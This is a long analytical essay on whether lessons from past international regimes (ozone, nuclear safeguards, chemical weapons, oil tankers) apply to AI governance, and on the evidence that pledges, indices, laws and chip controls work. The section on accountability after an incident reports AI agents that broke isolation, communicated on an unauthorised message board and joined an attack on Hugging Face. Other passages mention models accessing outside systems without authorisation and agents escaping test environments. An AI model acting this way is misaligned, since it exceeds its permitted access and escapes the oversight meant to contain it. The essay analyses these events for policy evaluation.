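| Before the rise | 54 (2002–2012) | 7 (2008–2012) |
| During the rise | 67 (2014–2016) | 15 (2014–2017) |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

These are central estimates, and the global figure for 2019 could be off by 10 thousand tonnes. Even so, this is unusually good evidence that an evaluation changed behaviour. Emissions fell soon after the exposure, and much of the fall was in the region the scientists had identified. A change in the price of the legal alternative could have contributed, but it would have had to come at just the right moment.

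The case also reveals weaknesses. Emissions had been rising for about five years before anyone published the finding. Eastern China accounted for only around half of the increase, and the rest remains unexplained because few monitoring stations are close enough to other industrial regions to trace emissions there. Foam made with the illegal gas will keep leaking it for decades.

Measurements can reveal gaps in the rules as well as breaches of them. In 2023 Luke Western and colleagues found that emissions of five little-known CFCs had been rising since 2010. Some of these gases probably leak from factories that use them to make other chemicals, which the Montreal Protocol allows, so compliance checks would not have identified those leaks as a problem.

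### Was ozone simply an easier problem?

Ozone was in several ways an easy case for international regulation. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, substitutes turned out to be affordable, and generals did not consider the chemicals vital to national survival. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites a US government estimate from the 1980s that controlling CFCs would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if it acted alone. By that estimate, the United States had a strong reason to act without a treaty. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid poorer members' costs.

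Methyl bromide, which farmers used to kill pests in the soil, helps separate the effect of evaluation from these advantages because it had the same panels and voting rules as CFCs but worse substitutes. Industrial countries were supposed to give it up by 2005, but American strawberry and tomato growers said they had nothing as good. Members granted the United States an exemption for that year equal to more than a third of its 1991 use. The panels reviewed each request, and the exemptions shrank but continued for over a decade. Good evaluation evidently could not make this phase-out as fast as the one for CFCs, so much of the speed of the CFC phase-out must have come from the substitutes.

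Military secrecy probably explains most of the difference in detection between the biological and ozone regimes. Meselson's team and the CFC-11 researchers both traced a source by working out where the wind had come from. But the Soviet Union kept investigators out of Sverdlovsk for 13 years, while air from China reached Korea, and scientists located the source region within a year of announcing the rise in emissions. Even with better panels, a distant station could not detect a well-run biological weapons laboratory, because the laboratory releases nothing the station could measure.

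Other differences are matters of choice. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention could appoint a standing scientific panel without agreeing on inspections. The panel could tell them which new techniques make a secret laboratory easier to build or detect, though it would not find one itself. The ozone treaty's members can also outvote a government that dislikes the evidence, whereas the biological treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block the panel.

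## Whether lessons from earlier regimes apply to AI

Copying the ozone treaty's scientific panels for biological weapons would make sense only if the panels helped to protect the ozone layer and would also help with a very different problem. People who want an AI agency modelled on an older institution have to make similar assumptions. A sound inference from one regime to another has four steps:

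1. The old regime had a particular feature.
2. That feature caused some of the regime's results.
3. It did so because certain conditions held.
4. Those conditions also hold for AI, or something else can take their place.

The argument needs all four claims to be true, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure of each of three claims, that the feature existed, that they have identified the right conditions, and that AI meets them, but only 50 percent sure that the feature caused the result. They should be about 36 percent sure of the whole argument. When an argument of this kind is weak, the old regime's record is little reason to expect the proposed agency to succeed, though the agency may still succeed.

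### Proposals that skip the evidence of cause

Many proposals describe a feature of an old regime and consider whether AI could have something similar, without first assessing how well the feature worked. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to check on states, looks for an AI counterpart to each, and rates its technical, institutional, political and temporal feasibility. A public database of company announcements, research papers and chip shipments scores well because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. But none of the four ratings measures how much a tool has contributed to nuclear safeguards. Krawec starts from the system's "significant success", which is reasonable for a list of options but doesn't tell a government which tools are worth paying for.

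Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, appeal to precedent more broadly in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They write that "we have governed global risks before", from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. That is true, but governments can govern a risk for decades and still reduce it only a little or not at all.

Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, attribute the IAEA's effectiveness to its central structure and a secretariat independent enough of politics to be an honest broker. Their example is the agency's 2003 report on Iraq, which is good evidence of that independence, but the invasion went ahead, so it does little to show that the agency had influence. To show that the agency is effective overall, they rely mostly on its reputation, writing that it is "widely considered" one of the most effective international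 organisations.

### Five security agreements

Wasil and colleagues chose to study five agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses because AI also has both. For each agreement, they asked what it was for, what powers it had, who made the decisions, and what happened when a member seemed to break the rules. They did not estimate what would have happened without the agreements.

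| Agreement | Inspections? | Example of non-compliance | How others found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards (IAEA) | Yes | Iran's secret nuclear work | An Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002 |
| START treaties on American and Russian arsenals | Yes | Russia's refusal of inspections | Russia refused openly |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Syria's chemical attacks | Victims, witnesses and investigators |
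| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive goods | No | Russia's obstruction of updates to the control lists | Russia objected openly |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | The Soviet weapons programme | Defectors |

They conclude that verification is essential partly by contrasting the biological weapons treaty with the nuclear, chemical and START agreements, where they write that inspections played "crucial roles". But they looked for an example of non-compliance in every agreement, so they found one in each, with or without inspectors. Iran's opponents exposed its nuclear programme before the IAEA confirmed the breach. They also credit the OPCW's power to carry out challenge inspections, which no member has ever requested. Biological weapons are also easier to hide, so inspectors are not the only difference between the agreements.

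The START case supports a narrower claim, that verification is needed to assess compliance. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, yet both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads. They may well have done so, but this was hard to confirm without inspections. Wasil and colleagues also make this narrower claim, and the evidence for it is much stronger than for the broader one.

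Some of their other lessons need less statistical support because the cause can be observed directly. Changes to the Wassenaar lists require every member's agreement, so Russia can block a change by objecting. Their advice on sharing benefits is harder to judge. Access to civilian nuclear technology gives states a reason to join the NPT, but according to Jo and Gartzke, the spread of that technology offset the treaty's restraint. An AI agreement that rewarded its members with advanced systems could have the same problem.

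### Forty-three works on one history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that use nuclear history to advise on AI, and selected 43. Each had to focus on AI risks or governance, engage with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. The works did not have to test whether the nuclear policy had worked. That is reasonable for a survey of how people use an analogy, but it means the works can't be counted as 43 pieces of evidence about which policies work. Many also discuss the same few episodes. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work is in the review, warn about learning from a sample of one, and Toby Ord notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals.

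Hatz's main finding is that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ. Researchers can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to make radical proposals easier to discuss, and to identify past mistakes to avoid. Only the third use requires evidence about what worked, because it depends on knowing why something failed.

The lesson of the 1946 Baruch Plan for AI depends on why the plan failed. The United States proposed an international body that would control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in America's lead. If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, a fairer offer might have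 succeeded, and AI negotiators should work on fairness, but better terms would have made no difference if Cold War tension was enough to defeat any plan.

### Counting uranium, chips and copies

Nuclear inspection relies heavily on accounting for scarce physical material, and several AI proposals would do the same with chips. All four steps apply to this idea.

The feature is a stock check. A plant lists its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location, and inspectors compare the list with what they measure:

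missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120, ships 100 and ends with 510, then 10 kilograms are missing. The IAEA assumes a country could make a bomb with 8 kilograms. Measurements are never exact, so inspectors have to judge whether a gap is just measurement error.

The evidence that nuclear material accounting works is mixed. In 1992 it helped expose North Korea, whose declared plutonium did not match the inspectors' samples. It failed in Iraq, which did not declare its secret material. Studies of the NPT as a whole can't isolate the effect of accounting. The evidence is fairly good that accounting can expose false statements about material inspectors can reach, but there is little evidence about how many governments it has restrained.

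Accounting depends on several conditions. Chips meet these only in part, and *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine an AI model's behaviour, meet hardly any of them.

| Condition | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few organisations can produce it | Yes | Yes, for advanced chips | Few can train the best models, but anyone with a copy can make more |
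| Taking some leaves a gap | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misuse shows up in the accounts | Usually | No | No |
| The amount needed stays about the same | Yes | No, it falls | One copy is enough |
| It gives off radiation | Yes | No | No |

Supporters of chip controls have a reasonable case. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that verifying AI agreements could become as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if inspectors focus on hardware and governments prepare the methods in advance. Backovsky and Bryson add that all computing needs machines, space and energy, and that American export controls on chips already resemble those on nuclear equipment. Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects, so there is no measurement error. Krawec considers hardware inventories hard to achieve for now, but mainly because no international body has the authority to demand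 them.

Inspectors could count every chip correctly and still not know what anyone did with them. A data centre could start the year with 100,000 chips, use them to train a forbidden model, and still have 100,000 at the end. Inspectors would also need trustworthy records of the computations. Checking those records is a different method from material accounting and would need its own evidence that it works.

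The number of chips that matters also changes, whereas the IAEA has used its figure of 8 kilograms for decades. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide system for stopping very large training runs, but they acknowledge that better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to build a capable model. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips and three months to train, and the number of chips needed falls by two-thirds each year, about 120 chips would be enough after four years. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts regularly revise the limit, but every reduction would give inspectors more sites to check.

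The accounting does not work for weights. If a thief duplicates a company's only copy, the opening and closing stocks are both one, and the formula shows nothing missing. If the company publishes the weights, nobody can count the copies. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes two experts who find "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful model in nuclear weapons. Controls on chips could still limit how many copies people run at once, but using an existing model generally takes far fewer chips than training it.

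### The debate over an IAEA for AI

Some of the best-known supporters of an IAEA for AI run the companies it would inspect. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the creation of the IAEA was a precedent, according to Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. *International AI Institutions* describes a proposal by Altman and colleagues for an authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how companies deploy their models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has cited the agency as an example to follow, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). António Guterres has also proposed an equivalent of the IAEA, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports.

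Backovsky and Bryson make a more detailed case, arguing that the IAEA combines political authority with technical skill and that no AI body does. They answer the common objection that AI has too many uses for one agency by noting that the IAEA already deals with nuclear technology in medicine, farming and law enforcement as well as energy. That answer is fair, but it doesn't address the problem of copying.

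Most critics argue that AI doesn't meet the necessary conditions. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, consider AI too different from nuclear technology for the model to work well. In October 2026 the Russian political scientist Vadim Kozyulin told the news site Lenta.ru that a similar agency was unlikely and that verifying a comprehensive ban was practically impossible. He cited the secrecy of advanced work, the number of users, and the speed at which the technology spreads. His objection is strongest against a ban on many kinds of AI, because a limit on the largest training runs would involve far fewer sites, at least until training methods improved.

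Other critics question the IAEA's record. Watson rejects the precedent in his title, *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed*. Wasil takes a milder view in Lawfare, arguing that proposals must account for the difficulties the IAEA and the OPCW have had in Iran, Syria and Russia.

Stewart (2023) argues in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that states act together only once they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. He thought the danger from nuclear weapons was clear, but that nobody had yet established how AI could destroy the world. He prefers the model of the IAEA's advisory missions, which review how well the countries that invite them guard nuclear material against theft and sabotage. This approach requires less of governments, and it suits model weights better than accounting does because a company has to stop a thief before the copy exists.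 But the countries with the worst security may never invite a mission, and those that do may already be keener to improve. Anyone copying these missions therefore needs evidence that the visits caused the improvements.

Bill Drexel and Michael Depp doubt that governments would agree to such intrusive oversight even if it were technically possible. Writing in Foreign Policy (2023), they called setting up an agency fast enough to keep pace with AI "likely a pipe dream". The failure of the Baruch Plan and the collapse of the talks on biological inspections support their view. But IAEA officials once assumed that governments would refuse tougher inspections, and governments asked for them after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme. Past refusals are therefore a useful but imperfect guide to what governments would accept after a serious AI accident. An agency set up only after such an accident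 might be too late.

Sepasspour and Law, also in *International AI Institutions*, object that safeguards took 40 years to reach their present strength. Backovsky and Bryson favour the model but agree that AI can't wait even as long as the IAEA took to open. A new agency might not have to repeat those decades of development. The OPCW took the IAEA as its model and could carry out challenge inspections from its first day in 1997. But governments still took more than a decade to negotiate the chemical treaty. Copying an existing model could save an AI agency years of trial and error, but would do little to speed up the negotiations.

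### Why famous regimes are a poor sample

*International AI Institutions* counts 35 institutions that people commonly cite as models for AI and 24 promising ones they rarely mention. Most organisations on such lists still exist, and studying only survivors can make a useless feature look valuable.

Suppose governments have made 50 agreements, 40 with inspectors and 10 without. Eight of the 40 succeed, and so do two of the 10. The success rate is 20 percent in both groups, so the inspectors made no visible difference. But a researcher who studies only the 10 successes will find that eight had inspectors, and may conclude that inspectors make agreements succeed, because the study leaves out the 32 agreements that had inspectors and failed.

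Wasil and colleagues, for example, devote their case study of export controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement and mention its stricter Cold War predecessor, which closed in 1994, only as background. Comparing the two might have revealed more about the effects of strictness, although the end of the Cold War would have complicated the comparison.

Regimes can also survive without succeeding. The whaling commission still exists, although it failed to protect most of the whales it was supposed to manage. Adding famous failures helps only a little, because people remember dramatic ones, such as the Baruch Plan and the Soviet biological programme, and overlook agreements that quietly achieved nothing. It is better to define a group first, such as every arms agreement in one region over a century, and then study all of them, whatever their results. Lippert's comparison of 22 European agreements comes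 closer to this than the AI studies do.

### Two rules for the same ships

Comparing two rules within one regime avoids many of these problems. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) compares two rules for oil tankers. Tanker owners largely ignored limits on discharging oil but almost always fitted the equipment that the other rule required. Both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, so differences between countries or decades can't explain why compliance differed.

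*International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995) reports that about 0.4 percent of a tanker's cargo, or 400 tons on an average ship, stuck to the tanks after a delivery, and crews washed it into the sea. The strictest limit allowed a tanker to discharge no more than 1/15,000th of its cargo capacity on a voyage, or about 7 tons for a ship that size. Full compliance would have removed more than 98 percent of the pollution. But to detect violations, patrols had to catch ships far out at sea, or inspectors in oil-exporting countries had to notice that a tanker had arrived with suspiciously clean tanks.

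The separate ballast tanks on large new tankers cost about $5 million per ship, added $1,500 to each voyage and brought the owner no economic benefit. Careful handling of the oil could save $17,000 a voyage, though the saving often went to whoever owned the cargo. Oil and shipping companies generally supported the discharge limits, but most shipping states objected to the rule requiring separate tanks.

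This makes the comparison especially persuasive. If cost or industry support had determined compliance, owners would have complied better with the discharge limits. They also had no commercial reason to install the tanks, so they probably wouldn't have done so without the rule. Mitchell attributes the equipment rule's success to easier detection, credible penalties, the use of inspection systems that governments already had, and the prevention of most violations in advance. The comparison can't show which of these mattered most, and it measures compliance rather than how much oil stayed out of the sea. But it gives much better evidence about the design of a rule than a comparison of the IAEA with the Biological Weapons Convention.

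For AI, the lesson would favour rules about equipment that inspectors can check before anyone uses it, such as chips with built-in limits, over promises about how companies will use ordinary chips. The comparison with tankers seems to hold for manufacture, because a few companies make the most advanced chips and inspectors could check them at the factory, as they checked tankers under construction. It doesn't hold once the chips are in use. Tankers have to keep entering ports, where officials can look at the tanks and detain the ship, while a chip can spend its whole working life in one building. A skilled engineer might also be able to disable a limit on a chip, whereas an owner would find it hard to remove a ballast tank unnoticed. The tanker case is therefore a good reason to test such limits, and the tests should include people trying to defeat them.

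## What has been measured about AI governance so far

Few researchers have tested an AI rule the way Mitchell tested the two tanker rules. Most published measurements of AI governance count outputs, such as the policies and reports that companies release. A few concern outcomes, mainly whether employers obeyed one city law and how many chips smugglers got past export controls. Nobody appears to have measured how much harm any AI pledge, law or control has prevented.

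| Governance measure | Outputs | Outcomes | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledges and reports | Several detailed scores of what companies publish | Little evidence of what companies would have done anyway | No estimate |
| New York City's hiring law | Counts of published audits | Possible breaches, but no reliable compliance rate | No estimate |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Standards and guidance, still incomplete | None yet, because the duties do not apply until December 2027 | None yet |
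| US controls on AI chips | Licences issued and refused | Rough estimates of smuggling, and a dispute over delay | No estimate |

### Scores for company pledges

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and guarding their weights against theft. Nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence that each company met each one.

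A company got a point if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, with 13 percent.

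A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. On the security of model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average score was about 17 percent. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 percent, but with 11 zeros and no company above two-thirds, the average can't exceed 21 percent.) Companies have a decent reason to keep security details private, and a company that has excellent security but never describes it gets the same score as one that has none.

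Some of the high scores are no more informative. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because those without image or sound models passed automatically. All 16 got a point for joining a forum for sharing information because they all belonged to the same government consortium. All 16 also reported what their models can do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell the models.

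The study cannot show what the commitments changed, because nobody had scored the companies before they signed. Suppose a company met 15 indicators before signing, was about to meet two more for commercial reasons, and met 18 by the end of 2024. Its score is 60 percent, but only one of those indicators was met because of the pledge. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect a selection effect, in which the first group's business already fitted the promises better. They recommend that companies report on their actions about six months after making a pledge, partly to clarify what they would have done without it.

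### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices more broadly. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, judging them against absolute standards and choosing how much weight to give each indicator.

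| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
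| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five places. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have revealed good practices that outsiders could not see. Answering also earns credit directly, because engagement with the survey is one of the indicators.

The index is better suited to tracking change than a one-off study because 35 of its indicators carried over from the previous edition. The two new indicators cover safety incidents and military use, and they could account for part of any drop in a company's score.

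The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold, and that some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Researchers who checked companies only against their current promises would miss this, because a company can drop a demanding promise and still comply with the rest. Evaluators therefore need to keep a copy of the original pledges.

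### What disclosure can and cannot show

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build their models, the models' risks, and how people use them. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney each scored 14 and shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks, or how they reduce those risks.

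It's hard to tell how much of the fall reflects companies becoming more secretive. The 2024 edition covered only companies that had agreed to submit a report. For the 2025 edition, seven companies submitted reports and the index team wrote them for the other six, including xAI and Midjourney, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Without those two, the average would still be only about 45, so they don't explain the whole fall. Many of the questions also changed in 2025, which could explain much of the rest.

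The large companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, ranked in the middle of the index. The index's researchers think such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a very high one. If so, publishing scores may improve the worst disclosures but do little for average ones.

Companies also report on themselves under the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the voluntary reporting scheme and introduced version 2.0 of the reporting form in May 2026. By September, 31 organisations had used it. Russo and Choi (2026), in *Governing agentic AI*, found that 26 of the 31 build or deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Twenty of those 26 reported specific ways of identifying agents' risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system,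 including the tools and data that an agent can reach.

The reports show what organisations say they do, although *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) describes them as evidence of how organisations are turning commitments into practice. After studying the scheme's first round, Brookings found the reports hard to compare and recommended stronger verification of the information in them. The new form adds tick-box questions, which make comparison easier. But the 25 reports from 2025 used an older form, so an apparent improvement between the two rounds could come from the change of form.

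The organisations also chose to take part. If developers with no safeguards for agents mostly stayed away, the share among all developers could be far lower than 20 out of 26, or 77 percent.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses certain software to screen or score job candidates must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If software passes 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

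For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. Eighteen employers had posted audit reports, and 13 had posted notices for candidates.

The researchers could not count the missing reports as breaches, because the law covers software only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, the software's output must be the only criterion, count for more than any other, or overrule the others. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets this test and don't have to publish their decision. The 18 audit reports would mean that 90 percent complied if 20 of the 391 employers had software that the law covered, but 9 percent if 200 did.

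Nearly all the published audits showed impact ratios above 0.8. The software may be fair, or employers with worse results may have concluded that the law did not apply to them.

In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible ones. The gap is good evidence of weak enforcement, because both applied the same law to the same companies, but it doesn't establish how many employers broke the law.

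The city could fix much of the problem by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses software that the law covers, with a penalty for false declarations. Failing to declare would then be a breach in itself. To learn whether the law reduced discrimination, researchers would also need hiring results from before July 2023, and preferably results from a similar city without such a law.

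### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Article 112 requires the European Commission to check every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. The Commission must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. These evaluations must cover how well national authorities enforce the Act.

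Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were late. Postponing may have been sensible, since companies can hardly follow unfinished standards, but lawmakers changed the duties before anyone could observe their effects. The delay also weakens the evaluation, because the Commission will have only 20 months of experience with most high-risk duties by August 2029, instead of three years, unless the evaluation date also moves.

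Researchers can use the delay to record how companies test hiring and lending software before the duties apply. But some companies may already be adapting. The Future of Life Institute notes that five AI developers published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. If companies that make or use high-risk software also adapt early, a baseline from 2027 would already include part of the law's effect, and comparing later practice with it would understate that effect.

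### Chip controls: licences, smuggling and delay

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The number of export licences it issues is an output, and a poor guide even to how many chips are sold. In August 2025, for example, the government began to license exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had made less powerful to comply with earlier rules, but Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying it.

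The number of smuggled chips is closer to an outcome. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on public reports about an illegal trade. The type of chip also matters, because 140,000 H100s, which are among Nvidia's more powerful chips, have about as much raw computing power as 930,000 H20s.

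In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate hearing that he now believed smuggling was happening, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). There is now much less dispute that chips are being smuggled, but the number is still heavily disputed.

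Even an exact count of smuggled chips would not show how far the controls have delayed Chinese AI. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. The controls' share of that gap depends on how large it would have been without them, and could be two months if it would have been five, or all seven if China would have caught up. In 2024 the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek said that its main problem was access to chips rather than money, which suggests that the controls had some effect. Opponents argue that the controls push China to make its own chips and to use them more efficiently. In that case, the controls could delay China less over time or even end up helping it.

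Chinese companies have also been able to use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. This is at least an explicit estimate of an effect, although a company hurt by a rule has a reason to exaggerate the damage. Researchers can eventually compare the estimate with Moonshot's actual release dates, but at one or two releases a year this will take a while.

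### Accountability after an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

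METR's job was to establish what the agents did, while the court may have to decide what OpenAI should have done. That would probably mean judging whether reasonable safeguards would have prevented the attack. Such counterfactual questions are usually easier to answer for a single event than for a whole regime. But the lawsuit could end in a settlement without any public finding, and even a verdict would provide little evidence about whether existing pledges and laws make such attacks rarer.

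OpenAI scored highest of any company on the White House commitments, and second-highest on the AI Safety Index a few weeks before the attack. One incident does not prove either score wrong, but both depend heavily on what companies disclose, and a company can disclose policies that look good while the barriers around its tests are weak.

Counting incidents would come closer to measuring impact, but the count depends on companies' willingness to report them. A company that looks for incidents and reports them will seem more dangerous than one that does neither. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta has also disclosed an incident.

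### Does the 2026 White House accord provide for evaluation?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", the president's term for AI. Each company is supposed to have internal controls on its most advanced models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

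The accord provides for evaluation of each company's controls, which the 2023 commitments did only in part. It doesn't appear to provide for any evaluation of the accord itself. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's statement that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" into law, but mentions no test for deciding when. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort, and called the accord "morally binding".

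According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company will form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each also aims to hold a meeting of its board committee by the January date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will be hired up to a month before the standards they need are ready. Each company will write its own standards, so a company with low standards could pass its audit more easily than one with high standards.

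Some signatories had already promised part of this. Anthropic, for example, had committed to third-party audits in its safety framework before the accord existed. If it hires an auditor in December, that will count as compliance, but the accord may have changed little.

Outsiders also need to know what standard the government applies. In September a coalition asked the Trump administration to publish its framework for reviewing the most advanced models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs full access to the framework while it works on legislation. Without the text, Congress can't judge whether the reviews are strict or whether officials follow their own rules.

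### How much evidence should come before regulation

There is little evidence about existing rules, and people disagree about how much evidence to require before adopting new ones. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that scientific understanding and systematic analysis should guide AI policy. They argue that policy should also produce more evidence, for instance by requiring companies to disclose more and by protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith.

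Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that evidence is valuable, but they warn against requiring too much of it before regulating. The available evidence isn't a fair sample of the risks, because companies control much of it and researchers find it easier to study familiar harms than unprecedented ones. Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.

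The two papers agree on much. Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals that would mostly help governments learn, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues would probably accept many of these. The harder disagreement is over rules that restrict what companies may build or release while the size of the danger is still uncertain.

AI changes so fast that its risks are hard to assess. Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, calls this problem the "AI evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report. Recent escapes of AI agents from their test environments have intensified the debate, according to *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* on the OECD's website.

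More evidence about the danger may not settle the argument over a rule, because the rule's value also depends on how many accidents it prevents. Suppose a rule would cost €1 billion a year and is meant to prevent an accident that would cost €50 billion. The yearly chance of the accident is either 1 percent or 10 percent, and both seem equally likely. The average is 5.5 percent, so the expected harm is €2.75 billion a year. If the rule prevented every accident, it would be worth adopting now, without waiting to learn which figure is right. But if it prevented only one in five, its expected benefit would be €0.55 billion a year, about half its cost.

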